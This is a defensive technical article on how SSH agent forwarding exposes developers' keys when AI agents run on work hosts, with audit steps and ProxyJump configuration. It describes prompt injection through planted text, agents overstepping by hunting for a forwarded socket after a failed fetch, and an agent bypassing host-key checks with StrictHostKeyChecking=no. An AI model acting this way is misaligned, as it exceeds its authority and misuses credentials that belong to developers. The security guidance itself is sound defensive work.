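An AI agent that works on a remote machine usually has a shell there, and it can use that shell to open a forwarded socket as easily as to run a test. The SSH protocol hasn't changed, but the host now runs a program, perhaps around the clock, that chooses its commands partly based on text other people wrote. The danger to the developer's keys depends mostly on which account the AI agent runs under and where it runs.

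### Prompt injection, compromised tools and overstepping

An AI agent can end up misusing a forwarded SSH agent for several reasons, and a safeguard against one may do nothing against another.

Prompt injection is text that an AI agent reads and follows as if it were an instruction from its user. The text might be in a bug report, a log file or package documentation. The attacker doesn't have to run code on the host, because the model issues the commands. A model that detects the injected instruction and refuses to follow it can therefore prevent the hijack.

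A compromised tool is malicious code in something the AI agent runs, such as a package's install script. The code can open the forwarded socket itself without the model seeing it, so a well-behaved model is no protection. For this reason, *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026), a design for giving AI agents their own hardware-protected keys, treats malicious code on the same host and people who plant text as separate adversaries. A malicious tool can also combine the two attacks by returning text that contains instructions.

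A model can also exceed its task with no attacker involved. Suppose the AI agent's own Git token doesn't cover a repository that the tests need. The fetch fails, the model tries other approaches, and one of them uses the developer's forwarded socket. This is still a hijack, because the developer never meant the key for that purpose.

*Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (Li, 2026) uses the term "hijacked authorized agent" for an AI agent that hostile content has redirected. The "agent" in this term is the AI agent, which may then hijack the SSH agent. In Li's example, a user asks an AI agent to find out why a job failed, and a poisoned log leads it to read files from another of the user's projects. The attacker needs neither root nor stolen credentials, because the user's account permits every command. The definition does not cover an AI agent that oversteps without hostile content.

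### The AI agent has root

An AI agent with root on the work host can use every SSH agent forwarded there. If a database administrator logs in with forwarding on, the AI agent can also use the administrator's key, which may give access to servers that the developer's key does not. The administrator may not know that an AI agent is running on the host.

Developers sometimes give an AI agent root access without considering it a large step. They let it use `sudo` without a password so that it can install packages, or they add its account to the `docker` group, which in a standard installation amounts to root on the host. Root inside a container is usually weaker, because the host's forwarded SSH agent sockets aren't visible there unless someone has mounted the directory that holds them.

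A single successful prompt injection, or a malicious install script that the AI agent runs with `sudo`, could expose the keys of everyone who logs in with forwarding. An AI agent that merely oversteps its task seems less likely to reach other people's keys, since it would have to look for a socket in a colleague's home directory and use root to open it. It might still do that if it is trying hard to repair a broken login.

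### The AI agent shares the developer's account

An AI agent that runs under the account the developer logs in to can open the forwarded SSH agent's socket without root, but it can use only the SSH agents that people forward to that account. In the hypothetical setup, it can use the developer's single key, which opens 31 other machines.

An ordinary colleague on the same machine cannot open the socket but may be able to leave text in a shared directory. The AI agent may then read that text and follow its instructions under the developer's account. This kind of prompt injection can let one user act through another's account without breaking any file permission. On a shared host, this is probably the most important change an AI agent brings.

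A compromised tool needs even less to hijack the forwarded SSH agent, because anything the AI agent installs runs under the developer's account by default. The AI agent can also exceed its authority by accident. If SSH_AUTH_SOCK points to a live socket when the AI agent starts, an ordinary `git fetch` uses the developer's key automatically, and neither the command nor its output necessarily shows this.

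Running the AI agent under a separate, unprivileged account keeps it from accessing the developer's forwarded SSH agent socket. This protection fails if the developer logs in directly to the AI agent's account with forwarding on, perhaps to fix a stuck job. The trap at Matrix.org relied on the same kind of login.

### The AI agent runs elsewhere and forwards the SSH agent itself

An AI agent on the developer's laptop can also put the keys at risk when it connects to a server. When it runs `ssh`, the SSH client reads the developer's configuration file. If an old rule in that file turns on forwarding for every host in the company's domain, as several people at Matrix.org had configured, the connection forwards the developer's SSH agent even though nothing in the command shows it.

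In that case, the AI agent exposes the keys, and the possible hijacker is root on the server or any process running under the account that the AI agent logged in to. Even if the AI agent does its task perfectly, it may still let an intruder use the developer's keys.

Prompt injection can steer the AI agent to a server that an attacker controls. This can be any machine on the internet if the forwarding rule covers all hosts, but if the rule covers only one domain, the attacker must first control a machine in that domain. A model that oversteps might also check the logs on all 30 production hosts when the task concerned only one, exposing the SSH agent to every host it connects to. A compromised tool on the laptop gains little from forwarding, because it can normally use the local SSH agent directly.

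The same thing can happen on the work host. If the AI agent there can access the developer's forwarded socket and connects to another machine with a configuration that turns on forwarding, the developer's SSH agent becomes reachable from that machine too. These risks are inferred from how the SSH client reads its configuration, not from a recorded incident.

| Position of the AI agent | Who can misuse keys | Whose keys |
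|---|---|---|
| Root on the work host | The AI agent and anything it runs | Everyone who forwards an SSH agent to that host |
| The developer's account on the work host | The AI agent and anything it runs | The developer, and anyone else who forwards an SSH agent to that account |
| Another machine, with forwarding on by configuration | Root on the destination, or any process under the login account there | The owner of the SSH agent that the connection forwards, usually the developer |

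### Ten windows a week

A forwarded socket works only while someone is connected, which makes the exposure look small. If the developer logs in to the work host with forwarding on twice each working day, for 45 minutes each time, the SSH agent is reachable for 7.5 of the week's 168 hours, or about 4.5% of the time.

This percentage applies to an event at a single random moment. It is misleading for a process that always runs, because that process is present for all ten logins. An AI agent that retries a failed fetch every half hour will make at least one attempt during every 45-minute login. A ten-minute job that starts once each working day, at a random time of day or night, has only about a one-in-three chance of overlapping at least one of the week's logins.

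Shorter logins give only limited protection. If the developer cuts each one to 20 minutes, the forwarded SSH agent is exposed for 2% of the week, but a hijacker still has ten opportunities a week to use it. At two seconds per host, the hijacker could log in to all 30 production hosts in a minute.

A case from November 2026 gives some idea of how fast an AI agent can use a credential. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX, an open-source framework for AI-driven security testing, to search GitHub for leaked application secrets. In one intrusion, an AI agent began taking data from Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's storage service for secrets, five minutes after it started the search, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*. Some of its requests failed because they used the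 wrong version of the interface, but it succeeded with the right one about 28 seconds later.

Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) points out that the five-minute figure comes from one case and is not an average. Accounts differ on whether Microsoft tied this intrusion to ARTEX or only to AI-driven software in general. The case did not involve SSH, so it is evidence only about speed. At that speed, the whole sequence could run nine times during a 45-minute login.

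### A clone that failed until the developer reconnected

Gabriel Huang published a demonstration of this kind of window in February 2026. The setup looks very similar to SSH agent forwarding, but the access did not come from a forwarded SSH agent.

Huang (2026), in *If You Run Long-Running Agents, Your VS Code Might Be Leaking Credentials*, describes an AI agent that he ran day and night on a Raspberry Pi, a small computer. The agent used OpenClaw, software that lets a language model carry out tasks a user sends by chat message. Huang gave the agent a GitHub token limited to the repository he wanted it to work on. He also worked on the Raspberry Pi himself, using the Remote-SSH extension of the code editor VS Code, and had turned SSH agent forwarding off.

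Huang connected with VS Code and started a background program in tmux, which keeps terminal sessions running after the user disconnects. He then closed the connection and asked the AI agent over WhatsApp to restart the program in that session, the kind of routine job he had set the agent up for. The agent restarted it.

He next asked it to try cloning an unrelated private repository from the tmux session. The clone failed because the system refused Git's connection to a VS Code socket under `/run/user/1000`. Huang says the socket did not exist while VS Code was disconnected. On Linux, a refused connection more often means that the socket file still exists but no program is listening on it, which would fit what happened next.

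Later Huang reconnected VS Code to debug something else and sent the AI agent the same request. This time the clone succeeded, and the AI agent listed three files, including `INTERNAL_ONLY.md`. Huang had not changed any settings or given the AI agent new credentials between the two attempts. The only difference he reports is that VS Code was connected.

The access came from a Git credential helper, a program that Git calls when it needs a password or token for a server. VS Code had made one available on the remote machine through its own socket. Huang attributes this to being logged in to GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. The helper's login covered all his repositories. The connection log showed an empty SSH_AUTH_SOCK, and the repository's address began with `https`, so Git wasn't using SSH for the clone, and turning agent forwarding off could not have prevented the access.

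The demonstration is one person's test of one setup. Huang told the AI agent to attempt both clones, so the test shows what the agent could reach, not what it would do unprompted. But it shows that an old session gained access to a developer's credentials because the developer happened to connect, which is the important feature of the ten windows. Huang calls this "temporal privilege escalation" and lists agent forwarding among the tools that can cause it.

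In an old tmux session, SSH_AUTH_SOCK would normally hold the path of a dead forwarded-agent socket, because the SSH server creates a new socket for each login. An ordinary fetch would fail, and the AI agent would have to search for the new socket. Many tmux users avoid this problem by keeping a link at a fixed path that always points to the newest socket. With that link, the fetch would start working whenever the developer logged in, as Huang's clone did.

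### Tests on shared computing clusters

Shared computing clusters are a good place to study these risks because many users run jobs on the same machines and exchange files through common storage. Li proposes TaskBound, a benchmark for such clusters. Each test would pair a user's task with an explicit policy on what the task allows and a fixed check for violations. The benchmark would measure whether the AI agent finishes its work, whether hostile content redirects it, and whether a defence makes it safer without making it useless. In July 2026, TaskBound was still under development, and Li reported no attack success rates.

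The available numbers come from a test of a defence. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, built AEGIS, which monitors an AI agent's file accesses, network connections and programs and compares them with a list of what its task permits. They ran four kinds of attack three times each on a single 256-core machine:

| Attack | How it works | Median data sent out before detection |
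|---|---|---|
| Shared files | Hostile text sits in project data that the AI agent reads | 68 bytes |
| Shared machine | Another user's job leaves hostile text in a place such as `/tmp` | 50 bytes |
| Compromised tool | A tool returns hidden instructions | 519 bytes |
| Several AI agents | One AI agent stages data and another sends it out | 503 bytes |

AEGIS detected all 12 attacks, typically after half a second. That delay mostly reflects the test's timing, because AEGIS reported once a second and the researchers started each attack midway between reports. A network monitor, a file-access monitor and a strict sandbox each caught two of the same four kinds of attack, and a system that looked for unusual behaviour in each AI agent separately caught none.

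In a second, simulated setting, all four attacks took over the AI agent and sent data out. The simulation tests whether AEGIS detects a successful attack. It produces the same outcome every time it replays a given attack, so it doesn't measure how often attacks on AI agents succeed.

Li and colleagues list SSH keys among the credentials an AI agent inherits from its user, but none of their four attacks is built around a forwarded SSH agent. They acknowledge that AEGIS can miss misuse of any resource not on its list. If the list covered network destinations, a login from the work host to a production host would presumably raise an alert. But the AI agent could still use the developer's key to fetch the wrong repository from the Git server without raising an alert, because the task requires access to that server.

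*Beyond Direct Access* (2026) is more informative about how often models follow hostile instructions. It tested attacks that aim to make an AI agent misuse resources, using OpenClaw with four models. On average, the attacks succeeded in 70.0% of runs with Gemini-3.5-Flash, 82.8% with Qwen3.8-Max, 84.1% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 89.6% with GPT-5.5. These rates are high, but the runs took place in a simulated environment, and the results do not single out SSH keys. They also measure only how often attacks succeed once attempted, and attempts may be rare on a private work host where the agent reads little outside text.

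### No recorded hijack by an AI agent

As of November 2026, no AI agent was publicly known to have hijacked a forwarded SSH agent. The five incidents that Ganesan analyses, all from 2025 and 2026, involved access tokens, repository secrets and keys stored on disk. In other 2026 incidents, AI agents did use credentials they found. In one campaign, described in Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*, they stole, tested and used keys on attackers' instructions.

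The lack of known cases is weak evidence of safety, because a login made through a hijacked SSH agent looks like an ordinary one. An investigator would need the AI agent's command history to tell them apart, and a compromised tool might leave no record there.

Another, more reassuring explanation is that attackers who find tokens in configuration files or keys on disk have little reason to wait for a forwarded login. Those credentials are easier to steal and work whether or not anyone is connected. That would make forwarded sockets a less common target, but it is little comfort to a developer who has removed every other credential from the work host and still connects with `ssh -A`.

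### Is an AI agent just one more untrusted process?

An experienced server administrator might object that none of this is new. Any process under the developer's account could always open the socket. Install scripts and test suites run other people's code every day, and the npm worm abused SSH_AUTH_SOCK by following prewritten instructions. On this view, an AI agent is one more untrusted process, and the old rules about forwarding already cover it.

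The objection is right about permissions. Ganesan argues that AI agents are still worse holders of credentials than human developers, because they read untrusted content, start subprocesses that their own safeguards do not monitor, and act at machine speed without a person checking each step. This only partly answers the objection, since test suites also start subprocesses and malware also acts quickly.

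The main difference is that an AI agent may treat untrusted content as instructions. For example, it may obey a malicious comment in a source file, which a compiler would ignore unless it had a serious bug. The Matrix.org attacker had to find a flaw in Jenkins before running any command, but someone targeting an AI agent may only have to file a bug report that contains instructions.

An AI agent can also adapt to what it finds. If a build script cannot fetch a repository, it stops with an error unless its author wrote a fallback. An AI agent may look for other credentials and use the forwarded socket, even if nobody planned for that. This makes accidental misuse plausible, which it rarely was with scripts.

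An AI agent is safer than a malicious install script in one respect, because its model can refuse to use the credentials it finds. Help Net Security describes a test by the security company GitGuardian in which an AI agent running on ARTEX found eight of nine planted credentials in every run where it investigated, but the model declined to use them. Refusal is hard to rely on, though, given how often the attacks in *Beyond Direct Access* succeeded, and it offers no protection when a compromised tool opens the socket itself.

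The objection therefore understates how easily an AI agent can become a hijacker, and it doesn't make forwarding any safer. Few administrators would knowingly forward their SSH agent to an account where an untrusted process runs all day. If the AI agent is "one more" such process, that is a reason not to forward to its account either.

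## Checking what a remote login exposes

A configuration rule or an editor can turn on SSH agent forwarding without the developer typing `-A`, so whoever is responsible for a work host should check whether it is on before an AI agent starts there. The check below begins on the laptop, moves to the work host, and ends with a written list of the machines a hijacker could log in to.

Checking what the work host can reach requires connecting with forwarding on, which can itself expose keys. To avoid exposing existing keys, the developer can start a second `ssh-agent`, load a new key that only the work host accepts, and forward that agent. The `ForwardAgent` setting can name the socket of a particular agent, according to OpenBSD's *ssh_config*, the manual page for the SSH client's settings. The check doesn't help on a host that an intruder may already control, because root there can hide processes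 and sockets.

### 1. The settings on the laptop

The command `ssh -G`, followed by a host name, prints the settings the SSH client would use for that host. According to Simplified Guide, a how-to site, the command applies all conditional rules and included files without opening a session. If the `forwardagent` line shows any value except `no`, the connection will request forwarding. The value may be a path or a variable name, so a text search for `ForwardAgent yes` can miss it.

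A `no` is less conclusive, for several reasons:

- Rules usually match the name the user types. A rule for `*.internal.example` doesn't apply to the short alias `work`, but it does apply when an editor or a script uses the full name. The developer should test every name in use.
- Rules can also depend on the laptop's network or the remote command, according to OpenSSH's *ssh_config* (2025). The answer at home may differ from the answer in the office.
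- Options on the command line override the files, so a shell alias that adds `-A` turns forwarding on anyway.
- Each account has its own configuration file. If the AI agent on the laptop has its own account, the developer should run the command there too.
- When the developer logs in to the bastion and then starts a second SSH client on it, that client reads the bastion's configuration. `ssh -G` on the laptop reveals nothing about the second connection.

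The order of the rules matters as well, because the client keeps the first value it finds for each setting. In this file, the developer has tried to make an exception for the work host:

```
Host *.internal.example
    ForwardAgent yes

Host work.internal.example
    ForwardAgent no
```

An exception that follows a wildcard rule has no effect, because the SSH client uses the first value it finds for each setting. The client reads the system-wide file last, so a rule there applies to everyone who hasn't set their own value. A contributor's branch of the code for OpenEmbedded, a project for building Linux systems, includes a system-wide file that turns on agent forwarding for every host. A developer could inherit a rule like that from a bastion without seeing it.

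The `ssh -G` output also shows other settings that can expose the laptop or its user's credentials. If `forwardx11` is on, root on the remote host can reach the laptop's graphical display, and OpenBSD warns that an attacker may be able to monitor keystrokes if `forwardx11trusted` is on too. If `gssapidelegatecredentials` is `yes`, SSH passes a different kind of login credential to the server. X11 forwarding and credential delegation are both off by default in OpenSSH, but the OpenEmbedded file turns on X11 forwarding for every host.

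Finally, a connection that is already open may not match the current settings. When several sessions share one connection, the forwarded SSH agent is always that of the first, or master, connection. With the `ControlPersist` option, OpenSSH can keep the master open in the background after the developer closes the last window. If the laptop stays online from 9:00 to 18:00 on five days, the forwarded socket could work for 45 hours a week instead of the 7.5 hours calculated earlier. OpenSSH 10.3, announced in April 2026, added the command `ssh -O channels`, which lists the channels open on a shared connection. An SSH agent channel appears there only during a request, so its absence doesn't prove that forwarding is off. It is safer to close the master with `ssh -O exit` after any change to the settings.

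In the running example, `ssh -G` on the laptop prints `forwardagent yes` for the bastion. The same command on the bastion prints `yes` for the work host, because of a system-wide rule.

### 2. The keys in the SSH agent

On the laptop, `ssh-add -l` lists the keys that the SSH agent holds. The developer in the example has one key, but many people will find old keys they had forgotten, and forwarding the agent exposes those too.

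`ssh-add -l` may list keys from the wrong SSH agent. It uses the socket in SSH_AUTH_SOCK, but OpenBSD notes that the client's `IdentityAgent` setting overrides that variable. Password managers that include their own SSH agent commonly rely on this setting. If `ssh -G` prints an `identityagent` line, the developer should run `ssh-add -l` against that socket as well. If `forwardagent` gives a path or a variable, the developer should check the SSH agent at that socket instead.

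A short list can also grow during the day. With `AddKeysToAgent` on, the client loads a key into the SSH agent the first time it reads the key from a file. A check at 9:00 may find no keys, but the production key may be loaded by 9:30, so it is better to check at the end of an ordinary working day.

The `ssh -Z` command, which OpenSSH added in August 2026, prints the keys the client will try on a particular server. This helps explain a login, but it doesn't show which keys a forwarded agent exposes. For example, the `IdentitiesOnly` setting can limit the client to one key for that server, but a hijacker who sends requests directly to the forwarded socket can still use all the other keys in the agent.

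### 3. Whether the SSH agent answers on the work host

The developer now connects as usual, but with the test key, and prints `SSH_AUTH_SOCK`. If the variable is empty, that session didn't receive a forwarded socket. Another session under the same account may still have one, so the developer should also look for sockets in `~/.ssh/agent` and, on older servers, in `/tmp`.

A socket file doesn't prove much either, because it can outlast the connection. According to OpenSSH, the operating system no longer clears away old sockets now that they are in the home directory. If several machines share that directory over a network, it may also contain sockets from the others, which don't work on this host.

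The real test is to set SSH_AUTH_SOCK to each path in turn and run `ssh-add -l`. OpenBSD's *ssh-add* gives three exit statuses, which are easier to interpret than the error messages:

| Exit status | Usual meaning here | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | An SSH agent answered and listed its keys | The SSH agent may be running on the work host itself; compare the key fingerprints with those on the laptop |
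| 1 | An SSH agent answered but listed no keys | The owner may have locked it, or may load a key later |
| 2 | No contact with an SSH agent | Nobody may be connected at the moment, or the account may lack permission to open the socket |

Status 2 causes the most false confidence. An administrator who runs the test at night, when every developer is offline, will get it from every socket. The test is valid only while everyone who uses the host is connected as usual.

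An administrator's claim that the server forbids agent forwarding also needs testing, because OpenSSH had a bug, fixed in version 10.0, that left agent forwarding on even when `DisableForwarding` was set.

In the example, the status is 0 and the list shows the test key. Normally, the list would show the developer's real key.

### 4. Which accounts and processes can reach it

The next test repeats `ssh-add -l` under the AI agent's account, using the path of a socket that has just worked for the developer. Status 0 means the AI agent can use the developer's SSH agent. Status 2 probably means file permissions blocked the AI agent, since the socket was working a moment earlier.

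That result covers only the AI agent's ordinary rights. The administrator should also check whether the AI agent's account can get root through `sudo` or the `docker` group, and should list everyone who has root or a login to a shared account, which is often more people than expected.

The command `ps -u`, followed by the developer's account name, lists the processes that can normally open the socket without root. In the example, the list includes the AI agent, its test suite and a forgotten web server from last spring. An attacker could also get in through that server, as one did through Jenkins at Matrix.org.

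### 5. What tmux, containers and services have inherited

An AI agent that has inherited `SSH_AUTH_SOCK` can use the developer's key by accident, so the next check is whether each process inherited it. On Linux, `/proc/<process number>/environ` shows the environment variables a process started with.

Checking one old tmux window isn't enough, because tmux by default updates a session's SSH_AUTH_SOCK whenever the user reattaches. Shells that are already running keep the old, dead path, but new windows get the new one. If the AI agent opens a new window for each job, its next fetch may succeed even though the last one failed.

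Background services usually start without the developer's environment variables, but a login script can pass them on. On a Linux system that uses systemd, `systemctl --user show-environment` lists the variables that the developer's own services would receive. An empty result rules out accidental use of the forwarded agent, at least until someone changes the script.

The administrator should check which directories the host shares with containers, especially the developer's home directory. Someone may also have set up a relay such as `socat`, whose socket can be anywhere. On Linux, `ss -xlp` lists listening Unix sockets and, when run as root, the programs using them. The command is also worth running inside each container.

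Whether SSH_AUTH_SOCK is set inside a container is weak evidence of whether the agent is reachable from there. In *SSH Agent Forwarding broken*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user of the Antigravity editor found the variable set in a container, but the socket it pointed to did not exist. The same container had a working socket when the user opened it in VS Code. Anyone who had tested only in Antigravity would have concluded that the container was safe.

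### 6. What a remote editor opens

Some development tools forward the SSH agent by default. VS Code's Dev Containers extension, which runs a project inside a container, does so if an SSH agent is running, according to Microsoft's *Sharing Git credentials with your container*. It also copies the developer's Git configuration into the container, reuses stored HTTPS logins, and lets the developer share GPG keys, which sign commits. DevPod, another container tool, forwards the agent automatically and shares Git HTTPS and Docker logins, according to its *Reuse local credentials*.

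These defaults are convenient for a person working alone in a container but a poor fit for an AI agent put there to keep it away from credentials.

The Remote-SSH extension installs a program called VS Code Server on the remote host and runs commands and extensions there, according to Microsoft's *Remote Development using SSH*. The extension connects through the laptop's SSH client, so the rules from step 1 can turn on forwarding for the editor too. The developer should repeat step 3 in the editor's terminal, because its variables may differ from those in an ordinary SSH session.

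Even if no SSH agent is reachable there, the editor may be sharing other logins, as Huang's clone over HTTPS showed. To check, the developer can connect the editor and then run `git ls-remote` from the AI agent's session with the HTTPS address of a private repository outside its task. The command should fail. If it lists branches, the AI agent can use a login it was not meant to have.

Fly.io, a cloud hosting company, examined the design of Remote-SSH in 2025 because it wanted developers to run AI coding tools on its machines. Its post *VSCode’s SSH Agent Is Bananas* describes a script that downloads a sizeable program to the server. The program then opens a connection back to the editor, through which the editor can browse and edit files, start shells and keep the program in place. The "SSH Agent" in the title is this program, not one that holds keys. The author would be nervous about using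 this on development servers and far more so on production servers. The post is a short technical opinion that doesn't test an attack, and its main concern is what the editor can do to the server.

Calif's *Vibe Hacking* describes an attack in the opposite direction, from the server to the developer's laptop. During an authorised test of a client's defences, Calif, a security company, took over a supposedly isolated server that a developer was using through Cursor, an editor based on VS Code. The testers found a route from the server through the developer's laptop into the internal network. A malicious extension on the server could use the editor's own features to run commands on the laptop. Calif reports that this worked with the default settings of both Cursor and VS Code, and traces the problem to Remote-SSH, which Cursor inherited from VS Code.

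This attack needs no forwarded SSH agent, so a developer could pass the first five steps and still be exposed.

Microsoft warns on the extension's page, *Visual Studio Code Remote*, that a compromised remote host could execute code on the local machine. It tells users to connect only to secure machines that they trust and whose owners they trust. Calif objects that many developers believe remote development is fully isolated and increasingly use remote hosts as sandboxes for AI agents. It would like the editor to ask for approval before an extension on the server can open or type into a terminal on the laptop, but understands from Microsoft that no such change is planned.

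Calif tested particular versions, and later ones may behave differently. But Microsoft's warning applies regardless of version, and it is hard to reconcile with running an AI agent that reads untrusted text under the developer's account. VS Code Server and its extensions are normally in the developer's home directory, so an AI agent using that account could alter them without root. Unless the AI agent has a separate account without root, the check should record the laptop as exposed whenever someone connects to the host with Remote-SSH.

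### 7. The list of onward destinations

The last step is to find out where each key from step 2 works. The best starting point is a central record of accepted keys, if the company has one. Otherwise someone has to check the lists on the servers and the developer's accounts on outside services such as GitHub.

The developer's `known_hosts` file, where the client saves host keys, is an incomplete guide to what a remote login exposes because it contains only servers the developer has connected to. In the example, it names 12 of the 30 production hosts. Some entries may also be unreadable, because the `HashKnownHosts` setting replaces new host names with hashes. OpenBSD notes that the setting leaves existing names unhashed, so the readable names may be only some of those in the file.

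Test logins from the work host can confirm the list, since they are subject to that host's firewall. The tests require the real key, so the developer should run them before the AI agent starts, and only on servers they have permission to test. The client's `BatchMode` option turns off password prompts, so it is practical to try many hosts in a row. It also turns off the prompt to confirm a new host key, so a login may fail only because the work host has never connected to that server. A wrong account name will also cause a failure.

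A login can also succeed because the client used a key file on the work host instead of the forwarded agent. Repeating the login with `IdentityAgent=none` tests for this by making the client ignore the SSH agent. If the login still works, the work host has access without the agent, and turning off forwarding won't remove that access.

In the example, every login succeeds with the SSH agent and fails without it. The list leaves out the bastion, as before. The developer also uses Remote-SSH, so the laptop goes on a separate line as exposed through the editor. A real list would name each production host:

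| Onward destination | Number of machines | Does the AI agent's task need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Git server | 1 | Yes |
| Production hosts | 30 | No |
| **Total before any change** | **31** | **1 needed** |

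## Turning forwarding off and using ProxyJump

If the developer only passes through the bastion to reach the work host, they can turn agent forwarding off, because OpenSSH's ProxyJump option fully replaces it by letting the laptop make every login itself. ProxyJump doesn't help when a program on the work host has to log in somewhere else, because that login starts on the work host and needs something there that can sign the authentication request.

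The developer in the example has both needs, because they pass through the bastion and the AI agent on the work host uses the Git server. Other logins from the work host may only be habit. A developer who is already on the work host may type `ssh` there to reach a production host, but they could also reach it through the bastion from a second terminal window on the laptop.

### How ProxyJump works

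OpenSSH has included ProxyJump since version 7.3, released in August 2016, according to *Small SSH config change becomes a massive time saver*. Oracle's *Using ProxyJump For Access Through a Jump Host* recommends it over agent forwarding, and the Matrix.org team adopted ProxyJump after its 2019 breach.

With ProxyJump set and forwarding off, a login to the work host goes like this:

1. The laptop's SSH client connects to the bastion and checks its host key. The SSH agent on the laptop signs a login for the bastion.
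2. The client doesn't open a shell there. It asks the bastion's SSH server to open a plain network connection to the work host and pass data in both directions.
3. Through this relay, the laptop starts a second SSH connection, this time with the work host. The two machines do their own key exchange, and the laptop checks the work host's host key.
4. The SSH agent on the laptop signs another login, for the work host. The signing request comes from the client on the laptop, so it never passes through the bastion.
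5. The developer gets a shell on the work host. The bastion relays an encrypted stream that it has no key to read.

A client requests agent forwarding when it opens a session. ProxyJump doesn't open a session on the bastion, so the bastion never creates a forwarded socket. The work host doesn't create one either as long as forwarding is off. But if a developer switches to ProxyJump and keeps `-A` out of habit, as in `ssh -A -J bastion.example work.internal.example`, the work host gets a forwarded socket, and the AI agent there may be able to use it.

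### A configuration for the example

These lines go at the top of `~/.ssh/config` on the laptop:

```
Host *
    ForwardAgent no

Host bastion.example
    StrictHostKeyChecking yes

Host *.internal.example
    ProxyJump bastion.example
    StrictHostKeyChecking yes
```

With `ForwardAgent no` at the top of the developer's configuration file, a `yes` further down or in the system-wide file has no effect, though `-A` on the command line still turns forwarding on. The manual page *ssh_config(5)* recommends putting general defaults at the end of the file so that rules for particular hosts can override them, but here the developer wants to prevent such overrides.

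ProxyJump also conflicts with an older option, ProxyCommand, which names a command for the client to connect through. The client uses whichever option comes first, so a forgotten ProxyCommand rule earlier in the configuration can disable the jump. After the change, `ssh -G work.internal.example` should print `forwardagent no` and `proxyjump bastion.example`. The developer should also close any shared connection opened before the change.

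On a client too old for ProxyJump, `ProxyCommand ssh bastion.example -W %h:%p` does the same job, as Red Hat shows in its guide to SSH bastions.

Copying files needs no further setup, because the usual tools read the same configuration:

| Task | Command on the laptop |
|---|---|
| Copy one file to the work host | `scp notes.txt work.internal.example:` |
| Browse and transfer files | `sftp work.internal.example` |
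| Synchronise a directory | `rsync -a project/ work.internal.example:project/` |

Without the configuration file, `scp` and `sftp` accept `-J bastion.example`, and `rsync` accepts `-e 'ssh -J bastion.example'`.

Developers also commonly use forwarding to copy files between two remote servers, because running `scp` on one server requires credentials there for the other. If a developer runs `scp` on the laptop and names both servers, the data passes through the laptop by default, and neither server needs credentials for the other. The `-R` option makes the remote host do the copying instead. OpenSSH (2026) began phasing out this option in version 10.6, partly because it requires credentials on the remote host.

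### What a compromised bastion can still do

An intruder with root on the bastion can no longer get signatures from the laptop, but the connection still passes through the bastion. The intruder can refuse or cut it, and can see when the developer connects, for how long and how much data moves.

Packet timing can reveal something about what a person is typing. OpenSSH's client counters this in interactive sessions by sending keystrokes at fixed intervals, 20 milliseconds by default, and adding fake ones for a while after the typing stops. This hides the typing rhythm, but an observer can still see that a session exists and recognize a large file transfer.

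A more serious attack is to connect the laptop to the wrong machine. The bastion makes the network connection in step 2, so an intruder there can direct it to a server of their own that poses as the work host. The laptop can detect this only by checking the host key. How strictly it checks depends on the `StrictHostKeyChecking` setting:

| Value | Host key not seen before | Host key has changed |
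|---|---|---|
| `yes` | Refuses | Refuses |
| `ask` (the default) | Asks the user | Refuses |
| `accept-new` | Accepts and saves it | Refuses |
| `no` | Accepts and saves it | Continues, with some restrictions |

The default `StrictHostKeyChecking` setting protects a developer who has connected to the real work host before. It protects less on the first connection, because many people answer "yes" without comparing the fingerprint. Changing the setting to `yes` removes the question, but someone must first put the correct host keys on the laptop. Those keys should come from the administrator or a console on the work host, since a key collected through a compromised bastion may be the intruder's.

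An AI agent that runs `ssh` on the laptop can make this worse. If a prompt about an unknown host key stops its job, the agent can easily bypass the prompt by adding `-o StrictHostKeyChecking=no`, which overrides the stricter setting in the configuration file.

Turning forwarding off also limits the damage if the laptop accepts a false host key. The intruder can still read the developer's commands, collect any password they type and send back altered files. But the intruder can't use the developer's login signature on the real work host, because the signature covers the identifier of the connection to the false host. With forwarding on, the intruder could use the forwarded socket to request a new signature for any server that accepts the developer's key.

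The bastion needs its own host-key rule in the configuration because the client generally doesn't apply the destination's settings to jump hosts. For example, `ssh -o StrictHostKeyChecking=yes work.internal.example` would check the work host's key strictly but leave the bastion's setting unchanged.

### Turning forwarding off on the servers

The client setting matters more because it works even if the remote host is hostile. A server can't access the developer's SSH agent if the laptop doesn't forward it. Server settings protect people who configure their own clients carelessly, but anyone with root on the server can undo them.

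On an OpenSSH server, `AllowAgentForwarding no` refuses only agent forwarding. `DisableForwarding yes` refuses graphical display, SSH agent, network, tunnel and Unix socket forwarding, along with any kind that OpenSSH might add later. Miller (2016) added it as a simple way to restrict an account.

`DisableForwarding` is wrong for the bastion because it also blocks the network forwarding that ProxyJump needs there. Developers who can no longer get through may copy their private keys to the bastion instead. The setting suits the work host better, though it may break a remote editor that needs network forwarding.

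OpenBSD warns in its manual page for the SSH server's settings that turning agent forwarding off with `AllowAgentForwarding` "does not improve security unless users are also denied shell access", because users can install their own forwarders. For example, a developer could use the SSH client's `RemoteForward` option to connect a socket on the work host to the SSH agent on the laptop. `DisableForwarding` blocks that route, but a user with a shell could still run a relay that carries the SSH agent's messages through the session's ordinary input and output.

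The warning is right about determined users but overstates the case against the setting. Such a relay needs a program on the laptop that connects to the SSH agent, and a hijacker who controls only the work host can't start one. The setting therefore still prevents accidental forwarding, which is probably the more common problem. An AI agent running on the laptop could build a relay, but it can normally use the local SSH agent already.

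ProxyJump also makes it practical to follow OpenBSD's advice on the bastion, because people who only pass through don't need a shell there. The bastion's `sshd_config` could contain:

```
Match Group developers
    AllowAgentForwarding no
    AllowStreamLocalForwarding no
    X11Forwarding no
    AllowTcpForwarding local
    ForceCommand /bin/false
```

The last line replaces the shell with a program that exits immediately, and `AllowTcpForwarding local` permits the kind of relay that ProxyJump uses. The other lines are necessary because forcing a command doesn't turn forwarding off by itself. OpenSSH (2026) added a warning about this to the manual in version 10.3. Administrators who need a shell on the bastion should stay out of the `developers` group and keep a working session open while they test the change.

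### When DisableForwarding did not disable it

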